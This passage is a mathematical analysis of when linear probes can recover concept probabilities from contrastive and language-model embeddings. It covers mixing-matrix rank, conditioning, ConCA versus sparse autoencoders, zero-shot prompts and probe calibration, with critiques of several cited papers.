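| Either or both | odds against landmark captions | p(c given x) |

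## When the mixing matrix can be inverted

The formula f(x) = A log p(c|x) + b maps a posterior to an embedding, and a probe has to invert that map. The mixing matrix is A = (L̂ᵀ)⁻¹L, where L̂ contains the differences between the anchor captions' embeddings and L contains the differences between the captions' posteriors. The diversity condition makes L̂ invertible. Multiplying L by an invertible matrix does not change its rank, so A has the same rank as L. The diversity condition puts no requirement on L, so it does not guarantee that A is invertible.

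### The direction that A always loses

Row j of L lists p(c_i|y_j) − p(c_i|y_0) for every configuration c_i. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so each row of L sums to 0, and so does each row of A. Adding the same number to all ℓ log-probabilities therefore leaves the embedding unchanged, and the rank of A is at most ℓ − 1 no matter how many coordinates the embedding has.

At best, one can recover the log-probabilities up to a common additive constant, or equivalently the log-odds. This is enough to determine the probabilities, because they must sum to 1. For the blurred photograph, the log-odds against "cat, indoors" are 3.58, 2.20, 1.39 and 0. Their exponentials are 36, 9, 4 and 1, and dividing these by their sum, 50, gives the original probabilities of 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02.

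Two published conditions do not account for the lost direction. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu et al.) restates the earlier theorem on next-word prediction and also requires that some choice of ℓ + 1 words make the square ℓ × ℓ version of L invertible. No choice of words makes it invertible, because the entries for each word sum to zero.

The other condition is in a corollary about probes in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. Liu and colleagues collect the columns of A that belong to one concept into a matrix Ã, with one column per value, and require a probe matrix W with WÃ ≈ I. For the animal, Ã has a column for dog and a column for cat, which add up to zero because they are all the columns of A. WÃ therefore maps (1, 1) to zero and can't be the identity matrix. The closest it can come is a matrix with rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½). For the photograph, this gives outputs of 1.10 and −1.10 instead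 of log 0.9 and log 0.1, but a softmax turns either pair into 0.9 and 0.1. The corollary's claim about probabilities therefore doesn't depend on the impossible condition WÃ ≈ I.

### When the loss fixes the offset

With CLIP's two-directional loss, one can use the captions' embeddings instead of their differences, as in the uniqueness proof. Take d captions that each determine a configuration. Let G be the matrix whose columns are their embeddings, and let row j of a matrix P be the posterior p(c|y_j). If the embeddings are linearly independent, the same algebra as before gives

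A = (Gᵀ)⁻¹P

The rows of P sum to 1, not 0, so adding a constant to all the log-probabilities changes the embedding, and A can have full rank. For example, in the dog-and-cat collection with arbitrary posteriors, a model with four coordinates can give each of the four captions its own axis. Its image embedding is f(x) = log p(c|x) + log 4, and A is the 4 × 4 identity matrix.

This model violates the diversity condition, because the differences between four caption vectors span at most three dimensions, but its A is still invertible. Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee invertibility either, since the two-coordinate model for the image-to-caption loss satisfies it and has a non-invertible A. The extra rank makes little difference to a probe, because the common constant cancels in any log-odds.

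### Counting dimensions

Twenty binary concepts have 1,048,576 configurations, so an arbitrary posterior has 1,048,575 independent log-odds. A 512-dimensional embedding cannot represent them all, and changes to the log-probabilities along at least 1,048,064 dimensions have no effect on it.

This does not mean that the posterior is lost. Suppose that every configuration has a caption y_c that determines it, and that the model reaches the optimal scores exactly. Then

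p(c|x) ∝ p(c) exp( f(x)·g(y_c) )

With the temperature again included in f, one can compute the whole posterior from the embedding. But an exact fit is possible only if the posteriors in the collection form a family with at most d parameters. Within such a family, A maps different posteriors to different embeddings, although it can't do so for all posteriors.

The number of parameters in the family depends on how the concepts interact. A factorised posterior has twenty, the log-odds of each binary concept. (A concept with k values needs k − 1 log-odds.) If each pair of concepts also has an interaction whose strength varies from image to image, that adds 190 parameters, and the total of 210 still fits into 512 coordinates. Interactions among three concepts would add another 1,140, too many for an exact fit.

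In the dog-and-cat example, A has rows (0, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1, −1). It removes any constant added to all the log-probabilities, and it also removes the log-probability of "dog, outdoors", because the column for that combination contains only zeros. If the posterior factorises, though, the other three log-probabilities determine the missing one, so the embedding (2.20, 1.39) gives p(dog|x) = 0.9 and p(outdoors|x) = 0.8 exactly.

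If the posterior does not factorise, this can give the wrong probabilities. The earlier picture shows either a dog outdoors or a cat indoors, and its correct p(dog|x) is 0.5. But A maps its log-probabilities to (−3.18, −3.18), the same point as those of a factorised posterior with p(dog|x) = p(outdoors|x) = 0.04.

*Complete or Sparse* describes what happens when even the factorised family is too large for the embedding. Its theorems concern classifiers whose true label probabilities are softmax(W\*z) for some hidden variables z. A model of captions has this form, apart from the captions' frequencies, if the posterior is factorised and z lists the log-odds of the concepts. Let n′ be the rank of W\* after the average row is subtracted from every row. Here n′ is the number of concepts. The linear recovery mentioned in the first section requires an embedding with at least n′ coordinates. With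 fewer, the best embedding is generically nonlinear if z varies over an open region.

In a simulation with n′ = 8, a nonlinear encoder reached a lower KL divergence than a linear one when the embedding had two, four or six coordinates, but both came close to zero with eight or ten. This held for three distributions of the hidden variables. A 512-dimensional embedding would therefore be too small for a collection with a thousand factorised concepts that varied separately, and probes would not reliably return the correct log-odds.

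### Noise and the condition number

An invertible matrix can still be hard to invert accurately. Suppose the two log-odds of the dog-and-cat collection, u for dog and v for outdoors, enter a two-dimensional embedding as

f_1 = u + v
f_2 = 0.05 v

The blurred photograph has the embedding (3.58, 0.069). Solving for the log-odds gives v = 20 f_2 and u = f_1 − 20 f_2, so an error of 0.05 in f_2 raises v by 1 and lowers u by 1. The estimated p(dog|x) then falls from 0.9 to 0.77, and the estimated p(outdoors|x) rises from 0.8 to 0.92. The same error in f_1 would change p(dog|x) by less than 0.005. Errors in f_2 do not affect the sum u + v, which is the log-odds of "dog, outdoors" against "cat, indoors".

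The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, and it limits how much inversion can magnify a relative error. It is about 40 for this matrix because the columns for dog and outdoors, (1, 0) and (1, 0.05), are nearly parallel. If they were exactly parallel, the condition number would be infinite and a linear probe could read only a combination of the two concepts.

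A probe's accuracy depends on how large a concept's effect is relative to the noise. A large condition number does not cause error by itself, since a probe with weights (1, −20) recovers u exactly from a noiseless embedding. Multiplying f_2 by 20 would reduce the condition number to 2.6, but the probe would be no more accurate if the noise in f_2 grew by the same factor. Penalising large weights, a common way to stabilise probes, adds further error here because it pulls the weight of −20 towards zero.

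Some evidence on the conditioning of L̂ comes from language models. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu and colleagues sampled many words from the vocabularies of three Pythia models, which are public language models of different sizes, and selected words whose embedding differences were as independent as possible. The singular values of the resulting matrix declined smoothly and became very small only in the last few dimensions. This supports the diversity condition, with poor conditioning in a few directions. It does not settle the rank or conditioning of A, because these also depend on how the words change the concepts' probabilities, which nobody can observe directly.

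### From configurations to single concepts

Even if A were known, a vector of a million log-probabilities would be awkward to use. *Concept Component Analysis* (ConCA) therefore replaces it with the stacked log-posteriors of the individual concepts. The proof uses a selector matrix S of zeros and ones. Each row of S corresponds to a configuration and sums the log-probabilities of its concept values, so the row for "dog, outdoors" gives log p(dog|x) + log p(outdoors|x). The new mixing matrix is AS, which has only 40 columns for twenty binary concepts.

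This step is exact for a factorised posterior, however uncertain the concepts are given the image. For other posteriors, Liu and colleagues rely on their assumption that the conditional entropy H(c|x) approaches zero. The KL divergence between the posterior and the product of its single-concept posteriors equals the sum of the single-concept entropies minus H(c|x). No single-concept entropy can exceed H(c|x), so the divergence also approaches zero.

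But a KL divergence weights each configuration by its probability, while A acts on the log-probabilities of all of them. Suppose a photograph almost certainly shows a dog outdoors, with probability 0.01 for a cat indoors and 0.0001 for each of the other two configurations. The log-probability of "cat, indoors" is −4.61, but the log-probabilities of "cat" and "indoors" sum to −9.19. If the three small probabilities fall to 0.001, 0.000001 and 0.000001, the KL divergence drops from 0.055 to 0.008, while the error in the log-probability of "cat, indoors" grows from 4.59 to 6.91. Liu and colleagues are right that the approximation is accurate for the likely configurations, but that is not enough for the theorem.

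The proof also has to remove the remainder, which contains log p(c|x, y). The lemma it cites instead bounds differences between averages of log p(c|x), and these differences make up the linear term that the theorem is supposed to keep. The per-concept formula therefore holds for factorised posteriors with suitable captions, but the low-entropy argument does not extend it to other cases.

To check the entropy assumption, Liu and colleagues trained probes for 27 concepts and computed the entropy of the probes' predictions. It was typically 0.1 to 0.3 bits for the smallest Pythia model and mostly below 0.15 bits for the two larger ones. These values depend on the scale of the probes' weights, since doubling the weights lowers the entropy without adding information. They also measure each concept separately, and twenty concepts with 0.15 bits each could have a joint entropy of 3 bits, as much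 as a choice among eight equally likely configurations.

More directions are lost with single concepts, because adding a constant to the log-probabilities of all the values of a concept leaves the embedding unchanged. With twenty binary concepts, the mixing matrix's 40 columns therefore have a rank of at most 20, one for each concept's log-odds. (If the loss fixes the offset, the rank can be 21, which matches the 21 coordinates counted earlier.) A linear map can return the log-odds of dog but not log p(dog|x), which is a nonlinear function of the log-odds.

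### Unmixing without labels

If A is unknown, the embeddings alone do not determine which directions are concepts, because u + v and u − v describe the dog-and-cat embeddings as well as u and v do. If there are more concepts than coordinates, many sets of concept values give the same embedding, even when A is known.

ConCA chooses among them by assuming that only a few concepts are present in any one text. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts in language models, make a similar assumption. They rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few learned directions out of many thousands, with the other features at or near zero. Liu and colleagues point out that zero has the wrong meaning for a log-probability, since log p = 0 means that the concept is certainly present. They therefore apply the penalty after exponentiating the features. ConCA computes its features with a linear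 map followed by a normalisation step, reconstructs the embedding with another linear map, and minimises

average of ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² + α · (sum of the absolute values of e(z))

Here z is the vector of features, f̂(x) is the reconstruction, and e is a smooth function used instead of the exponential because the exponential caused numerical problems. Combining four kinds of normalisation with three such substitutes gives 12 variants.

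Liu and colleagues trained them on embeddings of 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) from the Pile, a large text collection, with 32,768 features per model. They tested 27 concepts, using pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "accept" and "accepts" or "actor" and "actress". For each concept, they trained a probe on labelled words and matched its log-odds to one of the features. The table shows the average correlation for two ConCA variants and two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

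| Language model | ConCA, layer normalisation | ConCA, batch normalisation | p-annealing autoencoder | Top-k autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

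ConCA with layer normalisation had the highest correlation of these four methods on every model, but it is hard to credit the log-posterior theory for this. The theory requires a linear encoder, and layer normalisation divides each input's features by their spread, which is not a linear operation. The variant with batch normalisation, which keeps the trained encoder linear, did hardly better than the p-annealing autoencoder. The correlations also depended little on the strength α of the sparsity penalty, although sparsity is supposed to pick out the right solution. When Liu and colleagues restricted the embeddings of the smallest Pythia model to a range where the true exponential was stable, the exponential gave correlations of about 0.70, compared with 0.73 for their preferred substitute.

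This test compares features with another probe, not the true posterior, so a high correlation shows only that the two methods found similar directions. Correlation also ignores scale, and a feature could correlate perfectly with a probe while both gave wrong probabilities.

Liu and colleagues also tested the features on 113 datasets by training classifiers with 4 to 128 examples. ConCA often did better than the autoencoders, but the differences were not statistically significant. It had a clearer advantage on eight datasets whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for instance because they had been translated.

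Liu and colleagues also simulated five binary concepts with a ten-dimensional embedding, which has too few dimensions for the 31 log-odds needed to specify an arbitrary posterior over the 32 configurations. Linear probes still reached an accuracy of 0.923. They take this as support for the per-concept formula, though accuracy is weak evidence for it, as in their earlier simulations. ConCA's features correlated at 0.81 with the probes' log-odds, compared with 0.64 for the p-annealing autoencoder. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that ConCA recovers individual concepts, and that it is unclear whether A meets the conditions under which sparsity would guarantee this.

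### Conditions for recovering individual concepts

*Complete or Sparse* proves two results that go beyond recovery up to a linear map. One assumes that there are as many coordinates as hidden variables, and that neither the variables nor the coordinates can be negative. Within each class, the variables must follow independent exponential distributions, with the same entropy for every class, and all classes must be equally common. Then, among the encoders with the lowest loss and a fixed amount of variation within classes, the one whose outputs have the smallest average squared length gives each variable its own coordinate, up to scale.

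If h(z) = Az and a_i is column i of A, the average squared length of h(z) is a constant plus a positively weighted sum of the overlaps a_i·a_j with i ≠ j. No entry of A can be negative, because otherwise some non-negative z would produce a negative coordinate. The overlaps are therefore non-negative, and the average is smallest when they are all zero. Non-negative columns have zero overlap only if their nonzero entries lie in different rows, so each coordinate depends on one variable.

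This result does not apply to log-odds because it assumes nonnegative hidden variables, and log-odds are negative whenever a concept is less likely than not. In the paper's simulations, allowing negative hidden variables made alignment with single coordinates much worse. Moderate violations of the assumptions about entropy and the exponential distribution worsened it less.

The other result allows more hidden variables than coordinates but requires sparsity. At most k of the variables may be nonzero for any input, and any 2k columns of the true mixing matrix must be linearly independent. If two different vectors with at most k nonzero entries gave the same embedding, the mixing matrix would map their difference to zero. That difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so this would contradict the independence of the columns. The trained encoder maps exactly the same directions to zero as the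 true mixing matrix, so it also gives different sparse vectors different embeddings.

With such a guarantee, the sparse solution is unique once the mixing matrix is known, but learning the matrix from the embeddings is harder. In simulations, a sparse regression trained on the true values of the hidden variables recovered them almost perfectly. An unsupervised method reached a correlation of about 0.86 when only one variable was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active.

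ConCA does not meet the sparsity requirement, because it assumes sparse probabilities while A mixes their logarithms. Suppose a concept has probability 0.001 given one photograph and 0.0001 given another. It is almost certainly absent from both, and a penalty on probabilities hardly distinguishes the two values. But its log-odds are −6.91 and −9.21, and A mixes this difference into the embedding along with the differences for all the other absent concepts.

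## Reading one concept with a linear classifier

A linear probe for "dog" has to output the log-odds of dog against cat, whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The formula f(x) = A log p(c|x) + b expresses the embedding in terms of the log-probabilities of whole configurations, such as "dog, outdoors" and "dog, indoors". The probability of "dog" is the sum of the probabilities of these two configurations, and the logarithm of a sum is not a linear function of the logarithms of its terms. A linear probe may therefore be unable to recover p(dog|x) even when the embedding contains the log-odds of every configuration.

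### Adding up configurations

Let c_1 be 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and let c_2 be 1 for outdoors and 0 for indoors. The log-odds of each configuration against "cat, indoors" can then always be written as

a·c_1 + b·c_2 + J·c_1c_2

where a, b and J may depend on the image. Here a is the log-odds of "dog, indoors", b is that of "cat, outdoors", and J is whatever "dog, outdoors" has beyond a + b. The posterior factorises exactly when J = 0. Adding the two dog configurations and the two cat configurations gives

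log [ p(dog|x) / p(cat|x) ] = a + log [ (1 + e^(b+J)) / (1 + e^b) ]

If J = 0, the second term is 0 and the log-odds of dog is a, which a linear probe can read. Otherwise the second term depends on the place. It is close to 0 for a picture that is clearly indoors, close to J for one that is clearly outdoors, and changes nonlinearly in between. The table shows three equally common kinds of picture, all with a = −1 and J = 2.

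| b | Second term | p(dog given x) | Output of the best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1.43 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Two equal steps in b raise the log-odds by 1.33 and then by 0.55, so no linear probe is exact. The last column is what cross-entropy training converges to with unlimited data. Expected cross-entropy equals a constant plus the KL divergence of the probe's output from p(dog|x), averaged over the training images, so training picks the linear function that minimizes this average divergence. The offset w_0 makes the average output equal the average true probability, 0.54 here.

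The errors in this example are small because of a general bound. If J is the same for every image, the second term lies between 0 and J, so a probe that outputs a + J/2 is off by at most |J|/2 in log-odds. J is constant when the evidence for the animal and the evidence for the place are separate, so that p(x|c) is a product of one factor per concept. J then depends only on the prior. It is about 2 in a collection with 36.6% dogs outdoors, 36.6% cats indoors and 13.4% of each other combination.

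J can also vary from image to image. The earlier picture, which shows either a dog outdoors or a cat indoors, has a = b = −3.18 and J = 6.36, and the formula gives the correct log-odds of 0 for dog. Three coordinates are enough to preserve any such posterior, but the log-odds of dog is still a nonlinear function of them.

To avoid this problem, one can train a probe with one output for each of the four configurations and add the two dog probabilities. Each configuration's log-odds is linear in the embedding, so this softmax probe can be exact. It requires labels for the place as well as the animal, and for twenty concepts it would have about a million outputs. But it only needs to include the concepts that remain dependent on the animal once the image is known.

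For the same reason, a simple probe for "dog" does not require a fully factorised posterior. It is enough that, given the image, the animal is independent of all the other concepts together, even if those concepts depend on one another. Under this condition, the log-odds of dog equals the log-odds between any two configurations that differ only in the animal, and a linear probe can recover it as long as A preserves that difference.

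### Captions that name a single concept

Some captions make a linear probe exact even for dependent concepts. Suppose that the training captions include "a dog" and that this caption reveals nothing about the place. The posterior p(c|y) is then p(c)/p(dog) for every configuration with a dog and zero for the rest. In the PMI formula the factors p(c) cancel, which leaves

PMI(x, "a dog") = log [ p(dog|x) / p(dog) ]

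The sum over configurations is still there, but the caption has already carried it out inside the logarithm. The same holds for "a cat". If the encoders fit both captions, the difference between their scores is

f(x)·[g("a dog") − g("a cat")] = log [ p(dog|x) / p(cat|x) ] − log [ p(dog) / p(cat) ]

where f(x) includes the division by the temperature. The vector w = g("a dog") − g("a cat") with offset w_0 = log [p(dog)/p(cat)] is therefore an exact probe. The derivation uses neither the diversity condition nor the mixing matrix, and J can take any value. For the picture of a dog outdoors or a cat indoors, both captions have a PMI of log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the probe outputs the correct probability of 0.5.

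The assumption that "a dog" reveals nothing about the place is stronger than it sounds. People may leave out the place mostly when it is unremarkable. Suppose they write just the animal's name for 60% of indoor pictures but only 20% of outdoor ones. For the same picture, the odds of "a dog" against "a cat" are then

(0.2 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.48) = 0.37

and the probe outputs 0.27 instead of 0.5. For the blurred photograph, whose posterior factorises, this habit has no effect, because the factor for the place is the same in the numerator and the denominator.

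The encoders also need extra coordinates to fit these captions. With captions that name both concepts, two coordinates are enough for the image-to-caption loss when J is zero or comes only from the prior. Adding "a dog" and "a cat" raises the number to three if J = 0, and to four if J is a nonzero constant, because the scores of the new captions include the logarithms of 1 + e^b and 1 + e^(b+J). If a model has too few coordinates to fit every caption, using them for captions that rarely occur does little to reduce its loss.

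*SmartCLIP* (2025) raises a related concern that CLIP may lose an object that only one of an image's captions mentions. Its example is an image of a bear, a pen and a chair with two captions, each of which leaves out one of the objects. An encoder at the optimum could not lose an object this way, since the PMI of a caption depends on the objects it names. The concern therefore applies to encoders that fall short of the optimum, as all trained ones do.

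### Prompts as ready-made probes

CLIP's zero-shot classification uses text embeddings as the weights of a linear classifier. It takes one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and applies a softmax to the image's scores with the prompts. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) treats a prompt's embedding and a trained probe's weight vector as the same kind of object, a linear readout of f(x), and examines what both require of the embedding. The prompt's weights come from the text encoder and the probe's come from training, and this difference affects the probabilities.

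*Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* (2026) calls the softmax over prompts CLIP's zero-shot posterior. At the optimum, with prompts that each name one class and nothing else, the softmax gives class k the probability

[ p(k|x) / p(k) ] / Σ_j [ p(j|x) / p(j) ]

This is the posterior that would hold if all classes were equally common. In a collection with 80% dogs, the classifier assigns a dog probability of 0.69 to a photograph whose true p(dog|x) is 0.9. Adding log p(k) to the score of each class k before the softmax corrects this.

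The softmax also assumes that exactly one class is present, but the paper's classes are binary, so an image can contain several. If an image clearly shows both a dog and a ball, and the two are equally common, the softmax gives each a probability of 0.5, although both should be 1. The paper treats the softmax values as a first estimate and refines them with information about which classes occur together.

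A yes-or-no probe for a dog would need a caption describing the dog's absence, but few people write captions such as "no dog". With the two-directional loss, the score of "a dog" is log p(dog|x) plus a constant, whereas a logistic probe needs log p(dog|x) − log p(no dog|x). As the probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the first expression grows by 0.10 and the second by 2.40. Exponentiating and rescaling the score still recovers the probability. The two expressions nearly agree when the probability is low.

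Practitioners often average several prompts per class. This reduces noise if all the prompts mean the same thing, but it can do harm if they mention further concepts. Take the prompts "a dog outdoors" and "a dog indoors", and the same two for cats, and a picture with these posteriors:

| Configuration | Posterior |
|---|---|
| dog, outdoors | 0.68 |
| dog, indoors | 0.02 |
| cat, outdoors | 0.15 |
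| cat, indoors | 0.15 |

If all four configurations are equally common in the collection, the average score is −0.76 for the dog prompts and −0.51 for the cat prompts. The softmax of these averages gives the dog a probability of 0.44, although p(dog|x) is 0.70, because one improbable prompt sharply lowers an average of logarithms. Exponentiating the scores before averaging gives 1.4 for the dog and 0.6 for the cat, and 1.4/(1.4 + 0.6) is the correct 0.70.

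*A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (Mehta and Harchaoui, 2025) compares prompting with supervised learning more generally. Its direct predictor is the mean of the label given the image, which for a binary concept is the posterior. Its indirect predictor takes the mean of the label given a caption, then averages this over the distribution of captions given the image. The two predictors are equal if images, captions and labels come from one joint distribution and the label is independent of the image given the caption.

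Suppose all captions in the dog-and-cat collection name only the animal. The indirect predictor then gives "outdoors" a probability of 0.5 for every picture, whereas the direct predictor gives 0.8 for the blurred photograph. Mehta and Harchaoui call this part of the gap residual dependence. A second part, prompt bias, arises when the prompts relate to the labels differently than real captions do. The third is estimation error from finite data.

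Their condition applies to all the captions in a collection, but a single pair of prompts can give an exact probe even when the condition fails. For example, if some captions name only the animal and others only the place, an image captioned "outdoors" still carries information about the animal that the caption lacks. The condition therefore fails, but the score difference between "a dog" and "a cat" is still an exact probe.

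A trained probe needs labelled images, but it can use any direction in the embedding, including one that no short phrase matches, so it is not limited to what captions mention. If the encoder fits "a dog" and "a cat" exactly, a trained probe with enough data converges to the same outputs as the two prompts with the right offset. If the probe and the prompts disagree even with the right offset, either the encoder fits the captions badly or the captions carry information about other concepts. A fitted temperature can correct prompt scores that have the wrong scale, and according to *Language as a Label* (2025) this works better for CLIP-type models than for SigLIP.

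### Base rates

Researchers often train probes on balanced sets with as many dogs as other animals, even if dogs are rare in the collection where they want to use the probe. Let π be the share of dogs in the training set and π′ their share in the new collection. If the pictures of dogs look the same in both, and so do the pictures without dogs, Bayes' rule gives

new log-odds = old log-odds + log [ π′/(1 − π′) ] − log [ π/(1 − π) ]

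When the proportion of dogs changes, only the offset w_0 changes. If a probe trained on a balanced set gives a photograph a probability of 0.9, its log-odds are 2.20. In a collection with 10% dogs, the correction to w_0 is −2.20, which brings the log-odds to 0 and the probability to 0.5.

The correction fails if the other concepts change along with the dogs. Suppose dogs are mostly outdoors in the balanced set, but the animal and the place are unrelated in the new collection, so J falls from 2 to 0. According to the table above, the log-odds of dog then fall by 0.11 for some pictures and 1.98 for others, apart from any constant, so no single offset can account for both changes.

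When J comes only from the prior, the problem can be avoided by training on a labelled set in which all four combinations of animal and place are equally common. This balancing makes J zero and otherwise changes the log-odds of the configurations only by constants, so the linear probe for "dog" is exact for the balanced set. To recover the posterior for the original collection, one also needs a probe for "outdoors". One adds the constants back to a and b and puts both into the formula with J.

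Uselis and colleagues set a similar-looking requirement, which they call stability and describe as an idealization. The probabilities for each concept must not change when one retrains the readout on a different valid set of combinations. But the true posterior for a blurred photograph changes with how often each combination occurs. Stability and exactness are therefore compatible only for pictures that leave no doubt about their concepts, or if one corrects every probe to the same reference collection.

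### Penalties, sample size and label errors

Most software adds a penalty on large weights, which pulls the probabilities towards the base rate. Suppose the embedding's only useful coordinate is the log-odds itself, which is 2.20 or −2.20 equally often. The correct weight is 1. A penalty of 0.05w² reduces the weight to 0.83, and the output at 2.20 falls from 0.90 to 0.86. If the coordinate is ten times smaller, the correct weight is 10, and the same penalty lowers the output to 0.54.

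Penalizing large weights matters for unit-length embeddings because their coordinates are small, so the probe may need large weights. The exact probe from two captions is [g("a dog") − g("a cat")]/τ, and its length can reach 200 at CLIP's lowest temperature. A seemingly mild penalty can pull such a probe's probabilities close to the base rate without changing any predicted label. Fitting a new scale and offset on separate labelled images corrects uniform shrinkage but does not help if the penalty has shrunk some directions more than others.

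Correlations don't reveal the problem either. Liu and colleagues correlated the log-odds of probes on language models with the features of sparse autoencoders, and the correlations hardly changed when they made the penalty up to a thousand times stronger.

With too few labelled examples, the classifier errs in the opposite direction and becomes overconfident. A linear classifier on 512 coordinates can separate 513 images in general position whatever their labels are, and with random labels it has at least an even chance of separating up to 1,026. Once the classes are separable, scaling up weights that separate them always lowers the cross-entropy on the training images, so the loss has no minimum and the probabilities on these images drift to 0 and 1. Even when the classes overlap, the weights tend to be too large if there are only a few times as many images as coordinates.

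When the classes are separable, the direction that training finds also changes, because gradient descent approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes. That direction depends on the angles and lengths in the embedding. Uselis and colleagues analyse a binary case in which each combination of concepts has one input, whose labels are certain. They consider two rules for valid training sets. Under one, a set contains just over half of all combinations. Under the other, it contains one combination and all those that differ from it in a single concept. They prove that under either rule their requirements force the embedding to be a sum of one vector per concept, where the change in the embedding from switching one concept is at right angles to the change from switching any other.

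The log-posterior formula gives the same kind of sum when the posterior factorises, but it does not require right angles. The angles also make no difference to a probe trained without a penalty on enough data with overlapping classes.

Label errors cause a bias that more data cannot remove. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the best possible output for an image with p(dog|x) = 0.99 is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.89. The log-odds of the noisy label stays between −2.20 and 2.20, so it levels off for clear pictures and is no longer linear in the embedding.

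### More than two values

A concept with K values needs a probe with K outputs and a softmax. If the log-odds between any two values is linear in the embedding, this probe can be exact. A yes-or-no probe for one of the values generally cannot, because "not a dog" is again a sum. Take dogs, cats and foxes, and let u and v be the log-odds of dog and of cat against fox. The log-odds of dog against the other two together is

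u − log(1 + e^v)

For u = 2, this is 1.98 when v = −4, 1.31 when v = 0 and −2.02 when v = 4. Training one yes-or-no probe per class is common and often accurate, but it loses the exactness the softmax would have on the same embedding.

### The probing corollary

Liu and colleagues derive a statement about probes from their log-posterior formula for language models. They assume that the text x almost determines the configuration, so that p(c*|x) = 1 − ε_x for its most probable configuration c*, with ε_x close to zero. From this they conclude that the posterior nearly splits into p(c_k|x) for the concept of interest and a posterior for all the others. The embedding then becomes

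f(x) ≈ Ã log p(c_k|x) + (a term for the other concepts) + b

Ã is the single-concept matrix from the previous section. The closeness is again only in KL divergence, which can be small even when the logarithms of small probabilities differ greatly.

If two texts differ only in c_k, the term for the other concepts cancels when one embedding is subtracted from the other. If c_k is also binary, the difference is a fixed direction times the change in log-odds. Changing the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the embedding 4.39 units along this direction, and changing it from 0.01 to 0.99 moves it 9.19 units. This would explain the parallel word differences described in the first section. By the corollary, a linear classifier W with WÃ ≈ I separates the two texts.

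Separating one pair is a very weak requirement, since a linear classifier can separate any two distinct points. A probe that returns probabilities for many different texts must also respond to c_k with the right strength and ignore the term for the other concepts, which no longer cancels when those concepts vary. The proof doesn't address the need to ignore that term.

The paper is inconsistent about the classifier's output before normalisation. The corollary gives it as p(c_k|x), while the proof for binary concepts gives it as log p(c_k = 1|x). Log-probabilities are the right input for a softmax, but a binary logistic classifier needs the log-odds. For a probability of 0.9, the classifier would return 0.71 if its input were the probability and 0.47 if its input were its logarithm.

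The binary version also requires that w, applied to the second column of Ã minus the first, gives about 1. The correct value is 2, because the two columns add up to zero. A value of 1 halves the log-odds, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Liu and colleagues say they omit constant scaling factors, but the probabilities depend on these factors.

### The experiment with 27 concepts

The corollary's empirical support comes from language models. Liu and colleagues used 27 concepts from Park and colleagues, the same ones as in the ConCA tests, with between 4 and 228 word pairs each. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the embeddings of the two words in a pair, which stands in for Ã, and the weight vector of a logistic classifier trained to tell the two kinds of word apart. They scaled all the vectors to length 1 and multiplied the matrix of average differences by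 the matrix of classifier weights. Entry (i, j) of the product is the cosine between the average difference for concept i and the weight vector for concept j. The product was close to the identity matrix on Llama-2 and Pythia, and in further runs on Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1.

The experiment cannot show that the classifiers return probabilities. Scaling to length 1 removes the information that separates an output of 0.9 from one of 0.75. The word pairs are also unsuitable for testing intermediate probabilities, because "accepts" is clearly a third-person form and "accept" clearly is not. Most concepts have 50 pairs, or 100 words, and the largest has 456. Embeddings from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 have 4,096 coordinates, so a linear classifier could separate these words under almost any labelling, and its confidence would depend on the penalty rather than the posterior.

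In the main experiment, the directions and the classifiers came from the same words, which favours high values on the diagonal. When training starts from zero weights, every output is 0.5, and the first step moves the weights along the difference between the two class means, which is also the average pair difference. Under a strong penalty the weights stay close to this direction, so the cosine would be near 1 even if the words were assigned to the two classes at random.

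To check whether the reuse of words explained the alignment, Liu and colleagues computed the directions from one half of the pairs and trained the classifiers on the other half, with several random splits. They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels to measure how much alignment chance would produce. The diagonal stayed high with separate halves and clearly exceeded the shuffled baseline. A further set of eight contrasts, including positive against negative and authentic against fake, showed the same pattern. The reuse of words therefore does not account for the alignment. The result is good evidence that a concept's direction carries over from some words to others in these models, but it is not evidence about probabilities.

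The off-diagonal entries bear on whether a probe ignores the other concepts, and they deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Liu and colleagues require only that these entries be less than 1, which is true of any two distinct unit vectors. The relevant value is zero, but the entries for some of the 27 concepts cannot all be zero. Six of the concepts are differences between four verb forms, such as "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". The step from "add" to "adds" is the step from "add" to "adding" plus the step from "adding" to "adds", so only three of the six directions are independent if the same verbs supply them all. If the four forms were equally far apart, two of these directions that share a form would have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5. Other word pairs, such as "ant" and "black", can hardly be said to differ in only one concept.

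Two more checks address the theorem's assumptions. In the first, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on 70% of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was high for most concepts but unstable for the one with only four pairs. They take the high accuracy as a sign that the remainder in the log-posterior formula is small, though it is weak evidence for that, as it was in their simulations.

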